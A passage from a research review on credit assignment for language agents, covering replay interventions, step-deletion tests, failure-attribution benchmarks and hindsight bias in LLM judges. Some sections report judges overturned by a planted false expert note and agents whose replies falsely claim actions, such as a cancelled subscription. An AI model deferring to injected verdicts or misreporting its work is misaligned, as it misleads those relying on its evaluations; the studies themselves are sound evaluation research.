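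SEED, from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, applies self-distillation to agents. A stronger model first reads 1,440 finished episodes and writes a "hindsight skill" for each, such as a useful workflow or a mistake to avoid. The agent learns to write such skills itself. During reinforcement learning, it writes one after every episode, and SEED measures how the skill changes the log-probability of each token the agent produced. Writing $\Delta$ for this change, the token gets extra reinforcement of

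$$g = \text{sigmoid}(\beta\Delta)$$

on top of its GRPO credit. This number is always positive. Suppose a skill changes the shopping agent's chances of opening the right and wrong products from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta$ at 1 and one-token actions, the right click gets +0.62 and the wrong one +0.29. The wrong click still becomes less likely on average, because only the difference matters, but this assumes that the agent would write the same skill after either click. A skill based on a lucky success could endorse the wrong one.

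With a 3-billion-parameter model, SEED averaged a 91.8% success rate on ALFWorld, with the six kinds of task weighted equally. GRPO averaged 70.7% on the same basis, although the paper lists its average as 75.0%. SEED reached 87.0% without the distillation and 86.0% without the initial training on skills, so either part alone provides most of the gain.

Distillation also lets SEED's agent act without skills in its prompt. By contrast, an agent trained with GRPO while reading skills solved 80.5% of ALFWorld tasks with the skills and 60.2% without them.

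Zhu and colleagues compared SEED with FAULT, which converts diagnoses into numerical penalties. With a 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT did better on ALFWorld (91.0% to 84.3%), while SEED completed more WebShop purchases (74.2% to 71.5%) and answered slightly more search questions correctly. The ALFWorld results depend heavily on the setup. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues report 92.0% for SEED, but Zhu and colleagues measured 65.7% on unseen tasks. Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent scored only about six points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones.

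### Can advice help if it names the wrong cause?

The mug episode shows that a reflection can help even when its diagnosis is wrong, because it may contain a useful fact. Text can also change performance without containing any useful information. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts, and found that adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. A better second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the reflection found the real mistake.

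Correct diagnoses still seem to help more. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents were more likely to avoid a failure if their reflection correctly identified the failure, its location and its cause. Agents that found the right step but not the right cause avoided the failure less often. This is a correlation, and some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid.

An experiment could separate the diagnosis from everything else in the reflection by making many second attempts at the mug task with different advice:

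| Text shown to the agent | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Another try |
| Advice from an unrelated task | Any extra text |
| "The lamp is on desk 1" | The fact |
| "Look for the lamp before the mug" | The diagnosis |
| The whole reflection | Fact and diagnosis together |

If the third version works as well as the last, the diagnosis added nothing. At the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in success from 60% to 80% would take about 80 attempts per version. Bai and colleagues' replay experiment compares only the first and last versions.

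To test whether the diagnosis is true, researchers would instead have to restore the first attempt to just before the step named in the reflection as the cause of the failure, change only that step, and let the agent continue without reading any advice.

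## Does assigned credit match what happens when a step is changed?

Researchers can test any kind of credit, not just a written reflection, by restoring an earlier point in an episode, changing one step and letting the agent continue. If the shopping agent's wrong click deserves a credit of −0.3, agents that restart from the same results page should succeed 30 percentage points less often when a researcher makes them open the wrong product than when they choose freely, for example 30% of the time instead of 60%. Few researchers have run such tests on language agents, and the results depend heavily on the set-up.

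### One click, several effects

Zhang defines the causal credit of an action $a$ as a difference between two expected returns:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\right]$$

Here $a'$ is an alternative action drawn from a stated distribution $q$, and $z$ is the situation just before the step, which must be the same in both runs. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything after the step, including the policy that continues the episode, the step limit, the scoring rule and how chance events are handled.

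Changing any of these can change the effect. The wrong click has at least four effects, using the numbers from earlier examples:

| Alternative to the wrong click | How the episode continues | Effect of the click |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's average action | Same agent | −0.3 |
| Opening the right product | Same agent | −0.6 |
| Opening the right product | A later version that usually notices a wrong product | −0.1 |
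| No click | The other recorded steps, unchanged | 0 |

All four are correct answers to different questions. Training needs the advantage, −0.3. Someone deciding whether to add a warning to the agent's instructions may care more about the −0.6. The answers also depend on conditions at the time of the rerun. If the right product has sold out by then, every branch fails and the click appears harmless.

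### What a log can settle

Zhang states two propositions about when this effect can be known. The first says that restoring the situation is enough if both actions are possible there and both branches use the same continuation policy, scoring and treatment of chance. The average difference in return over repeated runs is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. Using the same random events in both branches may reduce the noise without changing what the test measures.

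The second proposition is that a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a coding agent clears a cache whenever a certain flag is set and leaves it alone otherwise. The flag is set half the time, the log doesn't record it, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Flag | Agent's action | Result | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
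|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Clears the cache | Success | Leaving it fails | Leaving it succeeds |
| Not set | Leaves the cache | Success | Clearing it succeeds | Clearing it fails |
| **Average effect of clearing** | | | **+1/2** | **−1/2** |

Clearing the cache is sometimes necessary and never harmful in world A, but never necessary and sometimes harmful in world B. The two worlds produce identical logs, so neither more logs nor a more capable judge would help distinguish them. A researcher could find out immediately by restoring the flag and trying both actions.

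Logs can still support causal conclusions if they record everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in the same situation. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, point out that language agents come unusually close to meeting the first condition. An agent's next action depends only on its recorded history and on random sampling, so the sampling works like a small randomized experiment. The first condition fails if the software condenses a long history and the log omits something that influenced the agent. The second condition fails more often. When the researchers resampled the next action four to six times at each of ten points, the agent chose the same action every time at five of them.

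Zhang sorts claims about credit into four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored intervention | Restoring the situation and running both actions | Restarting from the results page |
| Observational | Logs that meet both conditions | Comparing logged attempts that reached the same page |
| Model-relative | A model's account of the alternative | Trying the other click in a learned imitation of the shop |
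| Predictive | A score associated with success | A critic's estimate or a judge's verdict |

### Running an episode again from the middle

Researchers can change a step by resampling it from the agent's policy, substituting a particular action, or deleting it. Shah's replay tool can also replace the environment's reply, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from that point on. If researchers substitute an action, they have to execute it and show the agent the real reply, because with an invented reply they would be measuring the effect of the invention instead of the action.

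A restarted run can also succeed by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a set of failures in which 6.9% of reruns succeeded without guidance. It therefore compares each correction with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action at the same point and lets the agent continue. A correction gets credit only for the amount by which its success rate exceeds the placebo's.

It is hard to be sure that a restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They restored each state five times from identical files, with the same random seed, and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states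 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved files did not include the original run's position in its random number sequence, so every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed all the differences. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault, nor would comparing final scores, which never changed.

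A hosted language model adds further noise, since its output can vary even when the developer turns random sampling off. This noise is acceptable when estimating an average effect, provided the restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as the original process. Exact replay matters when a researcher wants to know what would have happened in one particular run.

### Re-drawing a step re-draws the later ones

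Suppose a three-step run failed only because of a bad decision at the second step, which the agent gets wrong 30% of the time. Re-drawing the second step cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Re-drawing the first step has the same effect, because the agent continues from there and makes the second decision again. Re-drawing the third step leaves the failure rate at 100%.

Shah noticed that we therefore can't locate the cause from the size of the effect, and proposed a "point of commitment" rule. The rule selects the latest step at which re-drawing still makes a difference, as judged by a confidence interval that excludes zero. It correctly selects the second step here, and it also found the right step when Shah tested it on a simulated run of this kind.

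The rule finds the last chance to save a run, which may not be where the run went wrong. Take the shopping episode in which the agent searches well, opens the wrong product and buys it:

| Re-drawn step | Success after re-drawing | Change in the chance of success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Opens the wrong product | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Buys it | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With enough reruns, the rule selects the purchase, because an agent on the wrong page still goes back one time in three. The wrong click did as much damage as the purchase, but the rule does not count it.

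The last column avoids both problems. It shows the success rate when the run is restarted just after a step, minus the success rate when it is restarted just before that step. The later decisions are re-drawn in both cases, so their effects cancel out. In the three-step run, the failure rate would rise by 0.7 at the second step and would not change at the first or third.

### Looking for step effects in a coding agent

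This difference is the quantity that He and colleagues set out to measure with SCAE, their replay method. Like the changes in the first shopping table, these differences add up to the outcome minus the expected outcome at the start, and each one has two parts:

$$\Delta_t = \underbrace{Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment's reply}}$$

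In the earlier out-of-stock example, choosing the right product after the search raised the agent's expected success from 0.6 to 0.9, and the page's reply then lowered it to 0.2. The step's total is −0.4, with +0.3 from the agent's choice and −0.7 from the reply. The two parts need different fixes, since better planning wouldn't have put the product in stock.

The study used 499 episodes in which a coding agent had to find the files that a bug fix would change. The outcome for the causal tests was the share of those files the agent found. The episodes were well suited to replay because re-executing 100 actions three times each gave identical output every time, and the software never condensed the agent's history.

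They then measured effects at 190 points in 38 of the tasks, using five evenly spaced points per episode and eight replays per estimate. Where the agent always repeated the same action, they executed a different one instead. This took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours in total.

About ten of the 190 effects (5.3%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Half of the measured segments showed no variation between replays, and in 16 of 70 episodes every estimated contribution was exactly zero.

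Eight replays are enough to detect only large effects. With the reported average variance of 0.034, an effect would have to be about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 to pass even the uncorrected test. Detecting an effect of 0.05 four times out of five would take more than 200 replays on each side of the step.

He and colleagues doubt that more replays would solve the problem. They found that the task explained 64% of the differences in how much replays varied, compared with 20% expected by chance, while the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost nothing. They conclude that uncertainty about the outcome is more a property of the task than of individual steps.

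That conclusion may not extend to other kinds of work. The agent found all the required files in 94% of the episodes, so there was little failure to explain. Because it could only read files, a bad step usually only wasted time. Each measurement also covered several steps, whose effects could cancel out. An agent that can delete a file or send a payment has more ways to ruin an episode in one step.

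### Deleting steps from successful episodes

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an intervention that takes much less compute. It deletes a step from a successful episode and re-executes the other recorded actions. The language model doesn't have to generate anything, so the tests run on ordinary processors. On ALFWorld, the tests took 61 seconds per training step, compared with 117 seconds for collecting the episodes.

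The method works through an episode in order. It removes a step together with any later actions that become impossible without it. If the task still succeeds, all the removed steps are redundant and stay out of later tests. If it fails, the step counts as necessary. In one episode, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table:

| Step removed | Later actions that become impossible | Label |
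|---|---|---|
| Goes to drawer 1 | Opening drawer 1 | Redundant |
| Goes to drawer 2 | Opening drawer 2 | Redundant |
| Goes to the countertop | Taking, cleaning and placing the knife | Necessary |
| Takes the knife | Cleaning and placing it | Necessary |
| Goes to the sink | Cleaning the knife | Necessary |
| Cleans the knife | None | Necessary |
| Goes to the side table | Placing the knife | Necessary |
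| Places the knife | None | Necessary |

Uniform credit would reinforce the drawer visits as strongly as taking the knife. The deletion test distinguishes them without a judge or a trained predictor.

But the test holds the agent's later choices fixed, including choices it made because of the deleted step. The agent didn't know where the knife was, so finding none in two drawers may have been its reason for trying the countertop. An agent that skipped the drawers might have gone to a cupboard next. The label "redundant" means only that the recorded route works without the drawers, so searching them may still have been a reasonable decision.

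Wen and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. Deleting an action that only gathers information, such as examining an object, never stops the other recorded actions from working, so the researchers count all such actions as necessary by default. They do test opening a drawer by deleting it, because it physically changes the environment, although the agent opens drawers mostly to see what is inside.

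Failed episodes are a larger gap, because deleting a step can't turn success into failure there. Wen and colleagues train a small language model on the labels from successful episodes and use it to find the first error in failed ones. On ALFWorld, the model matched the replay labels for 95% of steps in successful episodes. In failed episodes it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 85% of steps, but this measures agreement between two models, not agreement with replay results.

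A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with TrajEvolve solved 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. TrajEvolve also trains on shortened and repaired episodes, and these contributed more than step credit did, since removing them hurt performance more.

### Contradicting a reasoning step

An agent's written reasoning can also have little effect on its answer. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first step of a GPT-4o-based agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and had the agent continue from there. Another language model judged whether the new answer meant the same as the old one.

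Altering a reasoning step left the answer essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent still reached almost the same conclusion. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning on factual questions does not determine the answers, which come from what the model has memorized.

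Khanzadeh also describes another explanation, which is that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. The later reasoning did matter in those cases. Because the agent was free to recover from the false first step, a small effect is compatible with both explanations. The percentages are also imprecise. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall figure of 77% on 30 reasoning records.

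The mathematics result is more encouraging for credit assignment. When the model has to calculate its answer, changing a step usually changes the answer, so the steps have effects that token-level credit could capture.

### Agreement with annotated errors

Most researchers use a weaker test. They have people mark the step that caused a failure, then check whether a method picks the same step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known collection of these labeled failures, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together.

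Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. On the longer logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, the best step accuracy was 8.8%.

Scores have risen only slightly since then. In *ReCast* (2026), three newer language models read the failures in Who&When and a similar collection, TraceElephant, one step at a time. They picked the annotated step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Most were small or fast models, so stronger ones may do better.

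Other researchers generate labels by intervention. *AgenTracer* (2025) finds decisive errors by correcting an action and checking whether the run then succeeds. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels to find errors in new failures. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, the training set contained about 2,500 failed episodes.

Who&When Pro, a later collection, criticizes AgenTracer for regenerating the whole episode, because the part before the correction can also change. Who&When Pro instead replays the original beginning exactly and inserts a single error, a method that produced 12,326 labels. This makes the cause certain, but inserted errors may be easier to recognize than the ones agents make on their own.

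High agreement with annotations can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis replace the annotations with a test. A language model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the situation before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate minus the placebo's success rate.

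The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on 62 failed runs. The ranking is unreliable because none of the differences between models remained significant after statistical correction. But a gain of that size shows that language models can often find a step where a change would make the run succeed. Making one strong model intervene only at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

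These effects are far larger than those SCAE found, and much of the difference comes from the set-ups. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably. Placebo success averaged 3.5%, so almost any real repair was easy to detect. They also compared the original action with the best replacement a strong model could generate, whereas SCAE mostly compared it with what the agent would usually do. Their agents could also issue refunds and cancel orders, which can't be undone.

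A successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original mistake. If an agent reads an outdated refund policy early on, a model can intervene much later by opening the current policy just before the refund. Changing either step could save the run, but an annotation labels only one of them, which may partly explain why scores on Who&When are so low.

### A faulty step with no effect

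An annotator's label and the result of an intervention can differ even when both are correct. An annotator may correctly mark a step as a mistake even though fixing it would not change the outcome, because the agent recovered from it, the run was already bound to fail, or another mistake would have caused the failure anyway. For example, if a coding agent introduces two bugs and either one is enough to make the tests fail, the tests will still fail after only one is fixed.

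The definition of a decisive error used in Who&When makes such cases more likely. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and the earliest such error is selected. But the definition also assumes that the agent's later actions are corrected too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even if the real agent would have recovered from it, because correct actions from that point on would lead to success.

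A step that looks harmless can also affect what the agent does next. In an example from He and colleagues, a search finds nothing. No later step uses its output, and an annotator might see nothing wrong with it, but the empty result may lead the agent to leave the directory that contains the bug. By contrast, reading a long file can add thousands of tokens to the agent's history without changing anything it does next. Agreement with annotators therefore shows that a method identifies what people consider a mistake, which is useful for finding bad habits but doesn't measure causal effect.

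### Which kinds of credit have faced an intervention?

| Kind of credit | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Change in predicted return | SCAE measured this quantity by replay, but did not test a trained predictor such as RUDDER's |
| Fitted step rewards | Comparison with the benchmark's hidden rewards; no intervention |
| Progress estimates | Continuations served as a rival training signal, not as a check on the estimates |
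| Attention and internal signals | Deleting or suppressing reasoning steps within one response |
| Shapley values | Some methods calculate them from actual reruns, mostly in simulators |
| Hindsight probabilities | Exact calculations in small environments; none for prompted language models |
| Verdicts of a language model | RICOL's exact comparison in a corridor, and the repairs in *ReplayRCA* |
| Written reflections | Whole new attempts with and without the reflection |

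The verdicts used to train agents have not been tested by changing a step and seeing what happens. CriticSearch compared its labels with human ratings, and FAULT compared its penalties with another model's choices. The repairs in *ReplayRCA* show that language models can diagnose failures, but those models each chose one step and didn't score the others.

Even studies that intervene rarely check whether their replays match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other identified three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how often a restored run matched the original for any of the replay methods they examined.

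Checking a credit method doesn't require a reliable measurement of every step, so such tests may still be practical despite the number of continuations SCAE needed. A researcher could take 1,000 steps that a judge labelled bad and run one continuation from just before each step and one from just after it. A single pair would give almost no information about its step, but if the steps came from separate episodes, the average change in success across all the pairs would have a standard error of at most about 0.03. This would take 2,000 continuations, roughly the number SCAE used.

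## Does knowing the result distort the judge?

A hindsight judge knows how the episode ended, which the agent didn't know when it acted. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects people's judgment, and they distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out.

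### What happens to people

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible endings. Readers who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while readers told that the British had won gave it 57%. The supposed ending also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but their estimates were still biased toward it.

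Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a physician who goes ahead with a heart bypass. The operation should relieve the patient's pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. People rated the decision better when they read that the patient survived than when they read that he died. The same pattern appeared across five experiments on medical decisions and gambles, even though participants who were asked felt that outcomes shouldn't count.

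In the bypass case, someone who concludes from the patient's death that the risk must have been well above 8% shows hindsight bias. Thinking less of the decision because the patient died, even while accepting the 8% figure, is outcome bias.

Professionals make the same error about their own field. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points with the opposite change.

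Later work confirms both hindsight bias and outcome bias, but suggests that hindsight bias is usually modest. *The Hindsight Bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and also found hindsight bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment on outcome bias with 692 people and found a larger effect than the original.

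### When the outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the patient's death. A judge that knows less than the decision-maker, or can't evaluate what it reads, may learn something about the decision's quality from the outcome.

Suppose a judge can't tell whether a coding agent's change is correct, and half of such changes are correct. If correct changes pass the tests 90% of the time and incorrect ones pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this change is correct from 50% to 82%. The judge would be wrong to ignore the test result. But if it has already run the code and confirmed that the change works, the pass gives it no further evidence that the change is correct.

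The outcome is much weaker evidence about a single step when an episode has many steps. Suppose a good step in a fifty-step episode raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.57, about the most a typical step can do, and a bad one lowers it to 0.43. A judge that considered the two equally likely should, after a success, be only 57% confident that the step was good. A judge that approves of nearly every step in a long episode because the episode succeeded is giving the result far too much weight.

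### Hindsight tests on language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models on pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger one of 30 biases. It scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Hindsight bias averaged 0.33 and was positive in every model, ranging from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the models are now several generations old.

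A November 2026 study separates the effects more carefully. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked about them in four ways:

| Version | Does the model know the outcome? | What the model has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No | How likely the outcome is |
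| Reconstruction | Yes | How likely it was beforehand |
| Reconstruction with instruction | Yes | The same, setting the outcome aside |
| Confirmation | Yes | The foresight question again |

When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave lower estimates than they had without knowing the outcome, the opposite of hindsight bias. For Gemini at its higher reasoning setting, the gap averaged 4 percentage points. Dropping the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Gemini's by 0.9, which left Gemini's still about 3 points below those it gave without knowing the outcome.

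The models may overcorrect when they are told to ignore the result, although Jhang warns that familiar test items and noise in the foresight estimates could also contribute. The answer format mattered as much as the instruction. When Gemini gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its average shift went from −4.0 to +0.5 points. All these differences are below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference.

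Current models seem to show little hindsight bias when they estimate the probability of a simple event. This is only partly reassuring, because a credit judge has a harder task. It must read a long record and choose among many steps that could have caused the result.

### Showing the judge the rest of the run

He and colleagues tested this with the coding agents whose steps they had replayed. They gave GPT-5.5 the records of 70 runs and had it pick the step responsible in each. GPT-5.5 saw the whole run and its outcome in one condition, and only the first 60% of the run, without the outcome, in the other. The grading instructions were the same in both.

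On a scale from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end, the average position of the step the judge chose moved from 0.21 to 0.75. The average shift was 0.537 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.610), much larger than the 0.15 to 0.30 that He and colleagues had predicted before running the experiment. The judge chose a later step in 59 of the 70 runs and the same step in 10.

They had predicted the direction from a causal argument. In the failed shopping episode, a judge that reads only as far as the wrong click can see that it halved the agent's chances. The click did its harm by making the wrong purchase more likely, and that purchase made failure certain whatever came before it. If a judge reads to the end and takes the purchase as given, the click therefore seems to make no difference.

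Later steps are generally partly effects of the step being judged, so a judge that holds them fixed misses some of what that step did. Later steps also have causes unrelated to that step, such as the difficulty of the task. An agent is more likely to flounder late in the run on a hard task, and also more likely to fail, so a judge may blame the floundering for a failure that the difficulty caused.

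Two other judges, both Qwen models, shifted in the same direction as GPT-5.5. On 23 runs that all three judged, the shifts were 0.53 for GPT-5.5, 0.43 for the general-purpose Qwen model and 0.39 for the one specialized in code.

However, the judge with the shorter record sees neither the later steps nor the outcome, so the shift could come from either or both. Cutting the record also forces some of the shift, because the judge can't choose a step that was removed. A judge that picked steps at random would choose an average position of 0.5 with the whole run and 0.3 with the first 60%, a shift of 0.2 without any bias. The measured shift is more than twice that. The choice also moved relative to the visible steps, from about 36% of the way through them with the shorter record to 75% with the whole run.

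Some of the shift may be justified. When the judge was given the full record, 90% of its choices were steps that opened or revealed a file the agent had to find. If the crucial search came late, that step was the right choice. But such steps made up 41% of all steps, so the judge usually had earlier ones to choose from, and it tended to choose later ones. The replays hadn't identified any step with a reliable effect, so nobody knows which choices were correct.

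Caplan and colleagues' design would separate these explanations. A researcher could show a judge the same complete record twice, changing only whether the run is labeled a success or a failure. Any difference in the verdicts would come from the label.

### Judges that see only the final reply

Showing the judge only the end result creates a different problem, because a faulty step can leave that result unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a script that always handles requests correctly, then inserted one fault at a time, such as refunding the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged.

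A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these hidden faults, depending on the kind of fault, and it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often. Its input contained nothing that could distinguish the two, so these rates reflect only how often it flags certain types of request.

Mohammadi then separately varied what the judge saw and what it had to do. The table shows how much more often the judge flagged runs with hidden faults than the matching clean runs.

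| What the judge sees | What it has to do | Difference in flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Reply only | Check each step | about 0 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps, and the instruction to check each one also mattered. Even with that instruction, the judge usually passed replies in which the agent had followed the procedure but added a made-up claim, such as having cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. It caught one wording of the claim in all eight cases, but caught the other three wordings in only one of 42.

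This reply-only judge wasn't told whether the task had succeeded, so outcome bias can't explain its failures. But the comparison with clean runs would also be useful for testing hindsight judges, because a judge that is told a run failed will usually report an error somewhere. Researchers should also count how often it reports the same error when it is told that the run succeeded.

### A false verdict in the prompt

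In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that can investigate for themselves are still swayed by what they are told about the result. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had produced. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed its task. Then they added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

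The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and it overturned some for all four judges on all five sets of tasks. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the run anyway. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues classified 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The Claude judges were slightly more likely to reverse a correct verdict after a longer investigation, while the two open-weight judges were less likely to. The longer investigations didn't necessarily cause the Claude judges' reversals, since harder tasks may need more investigation.

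Unlike this note, an outcome score in a judge's prompt is usually true. But tests sometimes reject a correct patch, and a judge that defers to the score may then invent a mistake to explain the failure. The experiment measured verdicts on whole runs, so we don't yet know how much a false score would change the credit for individual steps.

### Does success excuse the wrong click?

In the successful shopping episode, the fair credit for the wrong click is −0.3. If a judge adds 0.5 to every step's score whenever the episode succeeds, the click gets +0.2, so the judge rewards a mistake because the episode succeeded.

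Over many episodes, this bias does surprisingly little harm. Attempts that open the wrong product succeed 30% of the time, so that click earns an average bonus of 0.15. Attempts that open the right one succeed 90% of the time, so that click earns 0.45. The average scores become −0.15 and +0.75, so the agent still learns to prefer the right product. This simple kind of outcome bias works like extra uniform credit. It still favours the better action, but it makes each score noisier, which defeats much of the purpose of using a judge.

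Hindsight bias can mislead the agent more seriously. Suppose two listings look identical on the results page and only one leads to the right product. Opening either is reasonable, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 after opening the wrong one is bad luck. A judge that has read the product page may score the wrong click as a mistake the agent should have avoided. If it gives −0.3 for each unlucky click and 0 for each lucky one, the score for opening a listing averages −0.15. The agent may then learn to keep refining its search instead of opening anything.

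Shifting the blame towards the end also causes an error that doesn't average out over more episodes, because the judge makes the same mistake in each one. If the judge always blames the purchase in failed episodes, the agent learns to leave the wrong page without buying, which is useful. But the judge's scores never discourage it from opening that page, so it can learn not to open it only from the noisy outcome reward.

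### Hiding the outcome and judging step by step

The most direct remedy is to remove the outcome from the judge's prompt. This discards evidence, particularly when the judge can't evaluate a step on its own. It may also have little effect, because the judge can often infer the result from the rest of the record. For example, an order confirmation for the right product shows that the shopping agent succeeded, even if the prompt doesn't include a score.

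Judging each step from the record up to that point keeps the final result from influencing the judgement, and He and colleagues argue that causal judgements should rest on the same information. The researcher must still decide whether to show the judge the environment's reply to the step. If the judge sees the reply, luck affects the verdict, which would bring back the unfair penalty for opening one of two identical listings.

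With this method, the judge can't use later events to see what a step was worth, which is the main advantage of judging in hindsight. The method also takes more computation. For a fifty-step episode with steps of equal length, the judge reads about 25 times as much text as in a single pass, unless the software can reuse its earlier processing.

Another option is to keep the outcome and the judge's verdict separate until credit is calculated. AgentEvolver does this, but its judge has already seen the score, so the outcome still enters the credit twice. Hiding both the score and the later steps from the judge would fully separate the two signals, but then neither could correct the other. For example, if a reasonable-looking change has a rare side effect that makes the tests fail, the judge approves the change, and the outcome reward still penalizes every step.

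### Instructions, quotes and blinded copies

Developers can also leave the information in the prompt and try to limit its influence. Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The expert's note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it did harm when that verdict was right and could help when the verdict was wrong.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
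|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence required for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Written lessons from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. If harmful reversals and helpful corrections count equally, the instruction helps overall whenever the judge alone is right more than 58% of the time. The evidence requirement helps overall only above about 85%, because it prevents few harmful reversals and still removes many helpful corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences.

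Requiring evidence has the same weakness as FAULT's quote check, since a judge can cite real evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. The requirement can also lead a judge to overlook mistakes that leave nothing to quote, such as a check the agent never made.

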